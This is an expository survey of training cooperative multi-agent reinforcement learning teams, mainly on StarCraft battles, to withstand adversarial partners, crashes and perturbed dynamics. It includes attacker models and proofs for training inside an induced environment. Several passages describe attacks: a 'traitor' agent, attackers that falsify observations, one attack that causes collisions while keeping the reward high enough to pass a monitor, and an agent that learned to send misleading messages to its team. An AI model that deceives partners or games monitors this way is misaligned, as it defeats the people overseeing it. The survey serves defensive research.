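# Training cooperative multi-agent policies to withstand adversarial partners and perturbed dynamics

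## Teams trained together that act on their own

In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn by trial and error to earn one shared reward. Proposed uses include drones, self-driving cars, traffic lights and mobile-phone base stations. The agents usually train together in a simulator, where the training program has access to all information, and then act separately, each using only what it observes. A team trained this way can win almost every game and still fail when one member breaks down or falls under an attacker's control. Robust training tries to prevent such failures by simulating problems during training. These may include an adversarial partner, which is a team member that is malfunctioning or controlled by an attacker, or a change in how the world responds to the team's actions.

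### The model, on eight marines

The standard model of such a team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Many of the experiments on robustness use small battles from the strategy game StarCraft II, and one of them, eight marines against eight marines, is enough to explain every symbol. Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, define a Dec-POMDP by eight components:

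- $\mathcal{N}$ contains the agents, numbered from 1 to $n$. Here $n = 8$, one agent for each friendly marine. The enemy marines are not agents, because a script built into the game moves them.
- $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of states. A state $s_t$ describes the whole battle at time step $t$ in 168 numbers, among them the position and health of every unit.
- $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of joint actions $\boldsymbol{a}_t = (a_t^1,\dots,a_t^8)$. Each marine has 14 actions: step in one of four directions, stop, attack one of the eight enemies, or do nothing, which only a dead marine may choose.
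- $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, \boldsymbol{a}_t)$ is the probability of each next state. The game engine supplies it, and it covers the enemy's script as well as movement and damage.
- $\Omega$ is the set of possible observations, and $O$ gives each agent its own: $o_t^i = O(s_t, i)$, 80 numbers about what lies near marine $i$.
- $R$ is the reward, the same for all eight: the damage done to enemies in that step, plus 10 for each kill and 200 for winning the battle.
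- $\gamma$ is the discount factor, usually 0.99, so that a reward 100 steps away counts for a little over a third of an immediate one.

Each agent follows a policy $\pi^i(a_t^i \mid \tau_t^i)$, which gives the probability of each action given the history $\tau_t^i$ of what that agent has seen and done. The eight policies together form the joint policy $\boldsymbol{\pi}$. The goal of training is to find the joint policy that maximizes the expected value of $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, the discounted sum of rewards.

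Each agent's narrow view makes this hard. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) sets each unit's shooting range at six units of distance and its sight range at nine. A marine therefore cannot tell a teammate who is out of sight from one who is dead. Even so, 35 of the 80 numbers in a marine's observation describe its teammates, five for each, by Lee and colleagues' count. Finding the best joint policy exactly is feasible only for toy problems. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024) puts the worst-case computation time at essentially doubly exponential, compared with polynomial for a decision-maker who sees the whole state.

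### Learning with everyone's information

Agents that will have only local observations in deployment can be trained with more information. In centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE), the training program may use the full state, all agents' observations and their network parameters, but afterwards each agent acts only on its own history. Amato traces the idea to older work on planning for teams and remarks that nobody has ever defined it formally. In practice, CTDE covers any use in training of information that the agents will later lack.

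One way to use that information is to learn the value of joint actions. Let $Q_{tot}(s, \boldsymbol{a})$ be the discounted reward that the team can expect if it takes joint action $\boldsymbol{a}$ now and acts optimally afterwards. A living marine has up to 13 usable actions, so eight living marines have up to $13^8$, or about 816 million, joint actions to compare at every step. A single marine could not use even a perfect list of those values, because it must choose without seeing the state or knowing what the others are about to do. Each agent can instead learn values for its own actions and ignore the rest of the team, but then its environment keeps changing because its partners are learning too.

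Value decomposition lies between the two. It learns one team value and builds it out of a separate value $Q^i(\tau^i, a^i)$ for each agent. An early version, the value decomposition network (VDN), simply adds the separate values up. QMIX, the method behind most of the robustness experiments on StarCraft, asks for less. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020), in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, require only that the team value never fall when an agent's own value rises:

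$$\frac{\partial Q_{tot}}{\partial Q^i} \ge 0 \quad \text{for every agent } i .$$

This condition is enough to let the agents choose alone. If one agent switches to the action with its highest $Q^i$, $Q_{tot}$ cannot drop. Once every agent has switched in turn, the joint action is at least as good as the original, whatever the starting joint action. Eight separate choices therefore find the best joint action by the team's own estimate, using at most $8 \times 13 = 104$ values. Amato refers to this agreement between separate and joint choice by its general name, the individual-global-max principle.

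In QMIX, each agent has a recurrent neural network, one with a memory of earlier steps, that turns its observations into values for its actions. A second network, the mixing network, combines the values of the agents' chosen actions into $Q_{tot}$. Its weights can't be negative, which enforces the condition. Other networks compute those weights from the full state, so the state can affect the mixture in any way, but raising an agent's value can never lower the total. Training adjusts all the networks together to reduce the squared difference between $Q_{tot}$ and a target, which is the reward just received plus $\gamma$ times the best $Q_{tot}$ at the next step. After training, the agents no longer need the mixing network and keep only their own networks.

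Rashid and colleagues use a small game to show the benefit of the looser condition. Two agents simultaneously choose A or B. They receive a reward of 8 if both choose B, 1 if only one does, and 0 if neither does. No sum of separate values for each agent fits these rewards, and the closest one gives about 6.5 when both choose B. In their experiment, the first agent could choose beforehand between this game and another that always gives 7. Agents trained with VDN estimated the value of both choosing B at 6.51 and took the 7, whereas those trained with QMIX learned the correct value and got the 8.

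Now suppose the team's reward when both agents choose A is 2 instead of 0. Each agent then does best by matching its partner's choice. QMIX cannot represent these rewards exactly, because each agent must rank A and B in the same order whatever its partner is doing at that moment. It still learns to play B, which is right when the partner also plays B. But if a fault holds the partner on A, an agent that keeps choosing B earns the team 1, when A would have earned 2. In their argument for QMIX, Rashid and colleagues look only for fixed, non-random choices because a best policy of that kind exists "as long as the environment is not adversarial".

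MAPPO, short for multi-agent proximal policy optimisation, is the other common CTDE method, and it has no mixing network. Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021) train two kinds of network in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*. An actor turns one agent's observation into probabilities for its actions, and a central critic estimates how much reward the team will get from the present situation. The critic can take in global information because the agents use only their actors in deployment. Training makes an action more probable if it leads to more reward than the critic estimated, and less probable if it leads to less. A clipping rule removes the incentive to shift any probability too far in one update.

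### The test beds

The StarCraft battles come from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), which Samvelyan and colleagues published to give researchers a shared benchmark in place of separate toy problems for each method. In map names, m stands for marines, s for stalkers (which shoot), z for zealots (which fight at close quarters), and MMM for a mixed force of marines, marauders and a medivac (a flying healer). The win rate is the share of games in which the team destroys the enemy before time runs out. *SMACv2* (2022) sorts SMAC's 14 official maps into symmetric battles, asymmetric battles in which the enemy has extra units, and "micro-trick" maps that require a particular manoeuvre. Only 2s3z of the four maps below is among those 14, though the software includes all four. The unit counts and actions come from Lee and colleagues. The win rates are medians from Yu and colleagues, measured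 with no attack and with the better of two versions of MAPPO's critic.

| Map | Units on each side | Actions per agent | QMIX win rate | MAPPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3m | 3 marines | 9 | 96.9% | 100% |
| 2s3z | 2 stalkers, 3 zealots | 11 | 95.3% | 100% |
| 8m | 8 marines | 14 | 97.7% | 100% |
| MMM | 1 medivac, 2 marauders, 7 marines | 16 | 95.3% | 96.9% |

These maps are easy, which is useful for work on robustness because an undefended team wins nearly every game, and a drop in its win rate under attack is easy to see. Each map also has the same units in the same starting places every game. The successor benchmark, SMACv2, randomises both for each game, so a team can't rely on a memorised opening.

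Level-Based Foraging is much simpler. Lee and colleagues take it from *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020) and run it with 5, 10 or 15 agents on a 20-by-20 grid with six food items. Every agent and every item has a level. Agents next to an item can collect it only if their levels add up to at least the item's level, so one absent partner can prevent the others from collecting it.

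### Why such teams break

This kind of training rewards agents for relying on each other. An important tactic in these battles is focus fire, in which several units shoot the same enemy until it dies and then turn together to the next. A marine learns to step into range because the others were firing alongside it in its training games, and the reward gives it no incentive to check whether they still are. Lee and colleagues attribute the brittleness to a lack of experience, since agents rarely encounter in training the patterns of interaction that arise when coordination partly fails.

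Agents explore by acting at random some of the time, but this gives a team practically no experience of a partner who is useless for a whole battle. In Samvelyan and colleagues' set-up, every action is random at first, and the share of random actions falls to 5% over the first 50,000 steps and stays there. At the beginning the whole team plays badly, so there are no competent teammates who could learn to cope with one bad partner. The program also later discards those games, because it learns only from the latest 5,000. Once the rate has fallen to 5%, the lapses are brief and independent, and the chance that a given marine acts at random for the next 20 steps in a row is about one in $10^{26}$.

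Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020) gave an early demonstration of the damage in *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a team with QMIX on 2s3z, without any defence, and attacked one of its two stalkers. Their attacker first learned, by reinforcement learning, which actions of that stalker would hurt the team most. It then altered the stalker's observations just enough to make it choose those actions. The changes were modest, totalling 8.3 on average across 96 inputs that each range from −1 to 1. The team's average score fell from 20 to 9.4 and its win rate from 98.9% to zero.

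A simpler test in the same work is more telling. Lin and colleagues controlled the stalker's actions directly for 500 games per method. The team won 99.8% of its games without an attack, 3.4% when the stalker acted at random, and 1% when the stalker took the action to which its own network assigned the lowest value. Random actions were therefore nearly as damaging as deliberately bad ones, and a broken controller might have done about as much harm.

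The fall in win rate could reflect brittle coordination, the loss of a fighter, or both. Under the least-valued-action rule, the stalker hid out of sight and left its team fighting four against five, which no training can make an even match. Lin and colleagues suspected that the cooperation that makes such teams strong also makes them vulnerable, but they ran no comparison that would separate the two causes. Yu and colleagues' win rates allow a rough one. On a map where five marines face six, a QMIX team trained for that battle won 75.8% of its games and a MAPPO team won 89.1%. Where eight marines face nine, QMIX won 92.2%. The units differ, and four against five is a somewhat worse ratio than five against six, so the figures do not transfer directly. Still, a fall to 1% or 3% looks far larger than the loss of one stalker would cause. Most of it probably happened because the team had never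 learned to fight short-handed.

Lin and colleagues proposed two remedies but tested neither. In the first, each agent would estimate its partners' values or rewards and use the estimates to identify a malicious one. In the second, the training program would treat every agent as a potential adversary so that the others learn to react. Later work has made progress on the second. By 2026, a team that Lee and colleagues trained against simulated attacks won more than three quarters of its games on 2s3z under each adversarial attack in their comparison.

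## What an adversarial partner can do

False observations, deliberately bad actions and random actions all ruined the agent team in Lin and colleagues' experiments, but a defence against one of these threats may do nothing against another. Calling a team robust therefore means little without saying which threats it must withstand. A threat is mostly defined by what the attacker changes, how many agents it affects, how often it attacks, what it knows, and what it is trying to achieve.

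### Five questions about a threat

An attacker can replace an agent's actions, falsify its observations, alter how the environment responds, or remove the agent from play. Replacing actions is the most direct method. False observations work through the victim's own policy, so they can only cause actions that the policy would choose for some input the attacker can produce. They can still do great damage, even when each agent's action looks reasonable. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2025), in *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of focus fire, in which marines all shoot at the weakest enemy. If small errors make each marine see a different enemy as the weakest, the marines split their fire and the enemies all live longer.

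Changes to the environment affect everyone at once. In *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) vary settings such as the size of obstacles for drones and the top speed of vehicles. Lee and colleagues make a simpler change by disabling one or two randomly chosen units. In a separate test, they start the team's units with 10, 15 or 20% less health, which worsens the team's starting position without changing the rules.

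Attackers can also target rewards, but only during training. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, flipped the sign of the largest 10% of rewards while teams were learning. The resulting QMIX and MAPPO teams won none of their test games on either of two maps. This attack corrupts learning, so it differs from an adversarial partner, which acts on a team that has already been trained.

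An attack can affect anywhere from one agent to the whole team, and how the victims are chosen also matters. Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, choose victims at random so that a clever choice does not inflate the attack's effect. In *Robust Multi-Agent Coordination via Evolutionary Generation of Auxiliary Adversarial Attackers*, by Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, the attacker may pick a new victim at every step. Changing victims leaves the team much less time to adjust than it would have if one partner were useless for the whole game.

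The main feature of the crash model in *Coach-assisted Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Unexpected Crashed Agents* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) is how long a crash lasts. Each agent crashes independently with probability $\alpha$ at the start of an episode and stays crashed until the end. Average scores in such a test can overstate a team's robustness to crashes because they include games without any. With eight agents and $\alpha = 0.1$, the highest rate in the paper's StarCraft tests, 43% of games have no crash.

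Attackers also differ in how much they need to know. Andam and colleagues arrange the possibilities on a ladder. At the top, the attacker has the policy's weights. One step down, it has pairs of observations and actions, from which it can train an imitation of the policy and attack that. Their own two attacks sit lower still:

- *Misalign* reads observations but not actions. It trains a network to predict each agent's observation from its teammates' observations, then searches for small changes that make the prediction fail. Observations from as few as 1,000 steps can be enough, and in several tasks it matched or beat the attack by imitation.
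- *Hadamard* reads nothing. It needs only the number of agents and the size and range of their observations, and it pushes the agents' observations in mutually perpendicular directions so that their views of the world diverge.

An adversary that controls a team member's actions can do serious damage even with little information. Guo and colleagues trained a "traitor" that saw only its own observations and earned reward when its team lost units or games. It cut QMIX's win rate from 96.9% to zero on 2s3z and from 100% to 6.25% on a map with eleven marines on each side. MAPPO's win rate fell from 100% to zero on both maps. The traitor did train against the fixed team, however, so it could learn about the team through practice. A defender has the team's networks and can give a simulated attacker full access to them during training. Zhu and colleagues argue for such strong assumptions when auditing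 a system, because weaker tests may miss real vulnerabilities.

Most attackers aim to lower the team's reward. Zhu and colleagues study one that aims at accidents instead. Let $J_C$ be the expected discounted safety cost, $J_R$ the expected discounted reward, $\pi$ the normal joint policy and $\tilde\pi$ the policy under attack. Their attacker solves

$$\max\; J_C(\tilde\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_R(\tilde\pi) \ge J_R(\pi) - \eta_R ,$$

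where $\eta_R$ is the loss of reward that a monitor would tolerate. A team under this attack can keep its usual score while its members collide, so a test that records only reward would pass it.

The table sets out five of these threats by the same questions.

| Threat | What changes | Agents affected | How often | Attacker's knowledge | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash (Zhao and colleagues) | Actions become random or "no move" | Each with probability $\alpha$ | Whole episode | None | None |
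| Traitor (Guo and colleagues) | Actions | One | Every step | Its own observations, plus practice games | Lowest team reward |
| Limited policy adversary (Yuan and colleagues) | Actions | Any, chosen step by step | At most $K$ changed actions | State, intended actions, remaining budget | Lowest team reward |
| Safety attack (Zhu and colleagues) | Observations, within a size limit | A fixed number, chosen at random | Every step | State and the agents' algorithms | Accidents at normal reward |
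| Hadamard (Andam and colleagues) | Observations, within a size limit | All or some | Every step | Number of agents, size and range of observations | Disagreement between agents |

### Noise, faults, other aims and sabotage

Work on robustness often merges four cases that differ in what drives the partner's behaviour. The mildest is random noise, which adds unrelated errors at each step. Li and colleagues include it mainly as a baseline because it is relatively easy to counter.

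A crashed agent does not intend to harm its team, but its fault persists. Zhao and colleagues show the effect in a small game in which two agents have 20 steps to touch two buttons on a 10-by-10 grid. Each step subtracts 1 from the reward and each button adds 5. When one agent crashes, a partner trained with ordinary QMIX touches the nearer button and then wanders about, while a partner trained with simulated crashes goes on to the other button. Neither partner can tell that anything is wrong, because each agent observes only its own location. The partner trained with crashes therefore heads for the second button every time. This does not reduce the reward when both agents are working, since the game ends as soon as both buttons have been touched. Some robustness therefore does not require detecting the fault. *Towards Fault Tolerance in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also treats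 faults as a separate problem, and adds a mechanism that detects them.

A partner may also competently pursue a goal other than the team's. In *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020) trained a team whose members exchange messages, then replaced one member with an agent that maximised only its own reward. With the others' policies fixed, this agent learned to send misleading messages that steered them to its advantage, even though it was not rewarded for harming the team. This happened in tasks where agents drew on a limited pool of reward or competed for resources, so the same agent might have been harmless in a task without that conflict.

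A saboteur minimises the team's reward and adapts to whatever its teammates do. Guo and colleagues' traitor first ran away from the fight and then interfered with its teammates.

Results alone often cannot distinguish these cases. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, the team did almost as badly beside a stalker that acted randomly as beside one that took its least-valued actions. Preparing for sabotage can also prepare a team for accidental failures, but only within a given set of behaviours. A team that can cope with the worst behaviour in the set can cope with the others, since by definition none of them hurts it more. But preparing for an attacker that can change only eight actions does not cover a controller that fails for sixty steps. A learned attacker also only approximates the worst case, and a team that prepares for malice may give up reward it could have earned beside a partner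 that is broken rather than malicious.

### A budget of K interventions

An attacker with unlimited control over enough agents can defeat any team, and training against it teaches nothing. Yuan and colleagues therefore cap the number of attacks. Their Limited Policy Adversary Dec-POMDP adds a whole number $K$ to the usual model, along with an attacker $\pi_{adv}(\hat{\boldsymbol a}_t \mid s_t, \boldsymbol a_t, k_t)$. At each step:

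1. Every agent chooses its intended action $a_t^i$ as usual.
2. The attacker sees the full state $s_t$, all the intended actions and its remaining budget $k_t$, and outputs the actions $\hat{\boldsymbol a}_t$ that the agents will carry out.
3. The environment moves on according to $\hat{\boldsymbol a}_t$, and the team receives the reward for those actions.
4. The budget falls by the number of actions that the attacker changed.

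Over a whole episode the attacker must satisfy

$$\sum_t \sum_{i \in \mathcal N} \mathbb{1}\!\left(\hat a_t^i \ne a_t^i\right) \le K ,$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the two actions differ and 0 if they match. The attacker has to ration its interventions, since one that spends them all in the opening skirmish has none left for the decisive moment. Several of the attackers used in robust training build on this model.

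The value of $K$ is not comparable across papers. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) adopts the same model but reduces the budget by one for each attacked time step, however many agents the attack hits. If an attacker changes one marine's action and then the actions of two teammates on each of the next three steps, Yuan and colleagues would count seven interventions, while Lee, Hwang and colleagues would count four.

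*Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems* (2026) determines how many disturbances it takes to make a strategy fail. This number is a property of the strategy, whereas $K$ is a setting the experimenter picks in advance. The method needs an explicit model of the environment, either given or learned.

### Holding up and recovering

A team may perform badly while a disturbance lasts and then recover completely, or cope with the disturbance and never get back to normal. Li and colleagues complain that research on cooperative agents uses "robustness" and "resilience" interchangeably, and they define the two separately. Let $\mathcal U$ be a distribution over disturbances $u$, and $\rho_0$ the usual distribution of starting states. Robustness is the expected return with the disturbance present:

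$$J^{\text{robust}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\, r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots \;\Big|\; s_0 \text{ drawn from } \rho_0,\ u \text{ drawn from } \mathcal U \text{ and active} \Big].$$

Resilience is the expected return after the disturbance has ended, starting from a state $s_u$ that it left behind at time $t_u$:

$$J^{\text{resilience}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\, \gamma^{t_u} r_{t_u} + \gamma^{t_u+1} r_{t_u+1} + \cdots \;\Big|\; s_0 = s_u,\ s_u \text{ drawn from } \rho_u,\ u \text{ over} \Big].$$

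Here $\rho_u$ is the distribution of those disturbed states. The second formula has an error in its time index, because the sum begins at $t_u$ but the condition labels the same moment 0. In the experiments, Li and colleagues start a new episode from the disturbed state, so time restarts at 0. Without this restart, a disturbance that ended late would shrink every later reward, regardless of how well the agents recovered.

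Both quantities measure the return a team earns, not how much return it loses under attack. So a team that earns 20 normally and 12 under attack counts as more robust than one that earns 10 in both conditions, even though the attack didn't reduce the second team's return.

Two pairs of simulated quadrotors, drones with four rotors, show the properties coming apart. In one task each drone flies to its own goal. When an attacker adds small, deliberately misleading errors to both drones' observations, they reach roughly the right area but drift and cannot hold their positions. Once the errors stop, they fly to their goals without trouble. This pair is resilient but not robust. In the other task both drones share a goal among obstacles. They still reach it, with minor collisions, when the obstacles become larger and more numerous. But when they start afresh from the state in which that disturbance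 left them, they accelerate too hard, overshoot and struggle to settle. This pair is robust but not resilient. (The headings in Li and colleagues' appendix have the two cases the wrong way round, though the descriptions are clear.)

The second example also shows a weakness in the measure. The drones began their recovery close to the goal, which is a good position, but they failed because it was unfamiliar. Li and colleagues suggest that the situation looked much like ones from training but called for a slightly different response. Each team also starts its recovery from the state it reached during the disturbance, so a team that copes well with the disturbance has an easier recovery, and the two scores are less independent than they look from the formulas.

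Other definitions measure recovery more directly. *Logic-Driven Semantic Communication for Resilient Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) requires agents to return to optimal actions within a maximum time and keep to them for a minimum time. A discounted sum includes neither limit, and a quick recovery followed by a relapse can score the same as a slow recovery that lasts. *Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* (2026) measures the extra work needed to regain acceptable performance, relative to the work remaining when the disruption began.

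### A blind medic and a slow partner

If the medivac's sensor fails on the MMM map and no longer registers injuries, the medivac stops healing even though its policy is working as trained. By the five questions, this is a fault, because one agent's observations change for the rest of the game with no knowledge or aim behind the change. Lee and colleagues' attacker produces a similar symptom on purpose by driving the medivac away. The team they trained against that attack learned a good response, sending wounded units to the medivac to heal and then back to the fight. The same response could waste the marines' time with a medivac that can't detect injuries, since standing next to it may not help.

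The budget model handles this case badly. It compares the action an agent carries out with the one its policy chose, and the blind medivac does exactly what its policy chose, so under a literal reading the fault uses none of the budget. One could instead compare its actions with those it would have chosen with a working sensor, but then a medivac that misses 40 chances to heal needs a budget of at least 40. Resilience is also hard to measure here. If the sensor comes back after 30 steps, some marines may already be dead, and a low score after that is a poor measure of how well the survivors recovered.

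A partner can be slow in two ways. If its motor is weak, it carries out every intended action but the world responds less than expected. That is a change in the dynamics, so again it uses no budget. If it reacts late, the budget it uses depends on how often its plans change. For example, it might intend to move twice, attack three times and move again, but stand still at first and do everything one step late. Three of its six actions then differ from the intended ones. The delay may hardly affect the battle, yet it uses three times as much of the budget as a saboteur's single retreat at the moment the front line gives way, because $K$ limits how many actions change rather than how much damage they do.

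Resilience also does not apply to a partner who is always slow, because the disturbance never ends. The slowness may not even be a disturbance if the team trained with a slow partner, since the team has already learned to wait and could instead be disrupted by a fast one.

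## Treating an attack as a change in the environment

QMIX and MAPPO can train a team to withstand an attacker, although neither includes any special mechanism for doing so. A learning algorithm only sends actions to the simulator and receives observations and rewards. If an attacker sits between the algorithm and the simulator and always follows the same rule, it affects learning just as any other feature of the game would. The scripted enemy marines on the 8m map, for example, are already part of the transition probabilities $P$, and a team can learn to fight them without a special algorithm.

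An attacker can also treat its victim as part of the environment. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) held the victim's policy fixed in a two-player game and included it in the game's transitions and rewards, so the attacker faced an ordinary one-player problem.

### One step of an attacked game

Lee and colleagues call their model of an attacked team a Joint-Adversarial Dec-POMDP, because its attacker alters both observations and actions. It consists of the usual Dec-POMDP plus an observation attacker $f_{adv}$ and an action attacker $\pi_{adv}$. Below, a hat marks whatever an attacker may have altered. Each time step has four parts:

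1. The observation attacker replaces the agents' true observations $\boldsymbol o_t$ with $\hat{\boldsymbol o}_t$, drawn from $f_{adv}(\cdot \mid \boldsymbol o_t)$.
2. The agents choose their intended actions $\boldsymbol a_t$ from $\boldsymbol\pi(\cdot \mid \hat{\boldsymbol o}_t)$.
3. The action attacker, which knows the true state and the intended actions, draws the executed actions $\hat{\boldsymbol a}_t$ from $\pi_{adv}(\cdot \mid s_t, \boldsymbol a_t)$.
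4. The environment moves to $s_{t+1}$, drawn from $P(\cdot \mid s_t, \hat{\boldsymbol a}_t)$, and the team receives the reward $R(s_t, \hat{\boldsymbol a}_t, s_{t+1})$.

A marine can therefore be attacked twice in one step, first when it chooses an action based on false information and again when it carries out a different action from the one it chose. Lee and colleagues use attackers that cut the dependence between two groups of agents, but the model allows any rule of this form. It also covers the budget model of Yuan and colleagues if the observation attacker changes nothing and the state includes the remaining budget.

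### The induced environment

The team controls only the choice of intended actions. Everything else can go into a single new environment, the induced environment, whose parts carry a tilde. Its state is a pair: the game's state and the joint action that the agents last executed. From state $s$, with intended joint action $\boldsymbol a$, the probability of moving to the pair $(s', \hat{\boldsymbol a})$ and the reward for doing so are

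$$\tilde P\big((s', \hat{\boldsymbol a}) \mid s, \boldsymbol a\big) = \pi_{adv}(\hat{\boldsymbol a} \mid s, \boldsymbol a)\; P(s' \mid s, \hat{\boldsymbol a}), \qquad \tilde R = R(s, \hat{\boldsymbol a}, s').$$

The agents' observations in this environment are the altered ones. Lee and colleagues' Theorem 4.2 equates the value of a joint policy here with its value under attack. For every joint policy $\boldsymbol\pi$ and every state $s$,

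$$\tilde V_{\boldsymbol\pi}(s) = V_{\pi_{adv} \circ \boldsymbol\pi \circ f_{adv}}(s) ,$$

where the subscript on the right lists, from right to left, who acts first: the observation attacker, the team, the action attacker. A team that does well in the induced environment does equally well in the attacked game, so any ordinary training algorithm will serve.

The transition formula above differs from the one Lee and colleagues print, $P(s' \mid s, \boldsymbol a)$, which draws the next state from the intended action. Under that formula, if a marine's intended action is to shoot but the attacker makes it retreat, the enemy still loses health. Because the StarCraft reward depends only on what happens to the enemy, the team would also receive the reward for the shot, and an attack on actions would have no effect. The paper also attaches the executed action to the current state, but it belongs in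 the next state because it does not exist until the agents have chosen. These slips are only in the written mathematics, and the definition of the model and the training procedure both use the executed action.

With the corrected formula, the proof is short. It rests on the Bellman equation, by which the value of a state equals the expected reward of the next step plus the discounted value of the state that follows. In the attacked game this reads

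$$V(s) = \sum_{\hat{\boldsymbol o}} f_{adv}(\hat{\boldsymbol o} \mid O(s)) \sum_{\boldsymbol a} \boldsymbol\pi(\boldsymbol a \mid \hat{\boldsymbol o}) \sum_{\hat{\boldsymbol a}} \pi_{adv}(\hat{\boldsymbol a} \mid s, \boldsymbol a) \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, \hat{\boldsymbol a}) \big[ R(s, \hat{\boldsymbol a}, s') + \gamma V(s') \big].$$

In the induced environment it reads

$$\tilde V(s) = \sum_{\hat{\boldsymbol o}} f_{adv}(\hat{\boldsymbol o} \mid O(s)) \sum_{\boldsymbol a} \boldsymbol\pi(\boldsymbol a \mid \hat{\boldsymbol o}) \sum_{(s', \hat{\boldsymbol a})} \tilde P\big((s', \hat{\boldsymbol a}) \mid s, \boldsymbol a\big) \big[ \tilde R + \gamma \tilde V(s') \big].$$

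The stored action from the previous step does not appear on the right-hand side, so the value depends only on $s$. Substituting the definitions of $\tilde P$ and $\tilde R$ turns the second equation into the first, with $\tilde V$ in place of $V$.

We still need to show that the equation has only one solution. Let $D$ be the largest gap between $V$ and $\tilde V$ at any state. Subtracting one equation from the other cancels the rewards and leaves $\gamma$ times a weighted average of gaps at later states, which is at most $\gamma D$. So $D \le \gamma D$, and since $\gamma$ is less than 1, $D$ must be zero.

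Yuan and colleagues proved the same equality in 2023 for attackers that always make the same change in the same situation. For attackers that randomise, they claimed only that the value in their induced environment is a lower bound on the value under attack. Their construction averages the reward over the possible executed actions separately from the next state, which removes the link between the reward and the next state that the same action produced. Their proof of the bound then treats $\mathbb E[fg] \ge \mathbb E[f]\,\mathbb E[g]$ as a basic property of expectations, but the inequality fails whenever $f$ and $g$ are negatively correlated. Storing the executed action in the next state preserves the link and gives exact equality for attackers that randomise as well.

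In code, the induced environment is a thin wrapper around the simulator that passes altered observations to the agents and altered actions to the simulator. The team must learn the value of its intended actions given the observations it receives, so Yuan and colleagues' pseudocode stores the intended action with the reward that the executed action earned. For observations, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) found in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* that an agent performed worse when trained on the true states instead of the altered ones.

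Because the attack is separate from the learning algorithm, researchers can swap the algorithm freely. Yuan and colleagues improved robustness with three value-decomposition methods, QMIX, VDN and QPLEX. Lee and colleagues did so with QMIX and MAPPO.

### Joint or solo

A game with one decision shows how the induced environment changes a team's choices. Agent 1 picks "joint" or "solo". Joint earns a reward of 1 if partner 2 helps and 0 otherwise, while solo always earns 0.6. The partner always intends to help, but an attacker overrides its action with probability $p$.

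In the original game, the intended pair "joint, help" is worth 1. In the induced environment, the same intended pair leads to the executed pair "joint, help" with probability $1-p$ and to "joint, no help" with probability $p$. Its value is

$$(1-p)\cdot 1 + p \cdot 0 = 1-p ,$$

while solo is still worth 0.6. Agent 1 should therefore choose joint when $p$ is below 0.4 and solo when it is above. At exactly 0.4, the two are equally good.

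Agent 1 can learn this without knowing that an attacker exists. If $p = 0.3$ and it tries joint 1,000 times, it receives a reward of 1 about 700 times, and the average of 0.7 is higher than the 0.6 it gets from solo. At $p = 0.5$, the average for joint falls to about 0.5 and the agent learns to work alone. This lowers its ordinary performance, because with a healthy partner it gets 0.6 when it could have gotten 1.

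### A guarantee against one attacker

Theorem 4.2 holds for one fixed attacker at a time, and it puts no limit on the damage another attacker can do. An agent trained at $p = 0.1$ learns joint and earns 0.9 on average. Against an attacker that always overrides the partner, it earns nothing. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a convenient notation for the difference, with $\Omega^\xi$ for the environment under attacker $\xi$ and $\mathcal B$ for the set of perturbations open to attackers. Writing $V(\boldsymbol\pi, \Omega^\xi)$ for the value of a policy there, training in one induced environment solves the problem on the left below, and a worst-case guarantee needs the one on the right:

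$$\max_{\boldsymbol\pi} V(\boldsymbol\pi, \Omega^{\xi}) \qquad\qquad \max_{\boldsymbol\pi} \min_{\xi \in \mathcal B} V(\boldsymbol\pi, \Omega^{\xi}) .$$

If the attacker may use any $p$ from 0 to 1, the answer on the right is solo, which guarantees 0.6. Such problems require planning for a set of possible dynamics.

The two problems differ greatly in practice. Lee, Hwang and colleagues trained teams against their Wolfpack attack, which targets one agent and then the teammates that respond. When Lee and colleagues tested teams trained this way on 2s3z, the teams won 92.7% of games under the Wolfpack attack but only 13.5% under the attack that cuts the dependence between groups.

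Training against several attackers helps, but it gives no worst-case guarantee. Yuan and colleagues point out that their theorem extends to an attacker drawn at random from a population. The team then maximises its average return over that population. Suppose half the attackers never override the partner and the other half do so with probability 0.7. Joint averages $(1 + 0.3)/2 = 0.65$, so the agent learns joint, but it earns only 0.3 against the more aggressive attackers.

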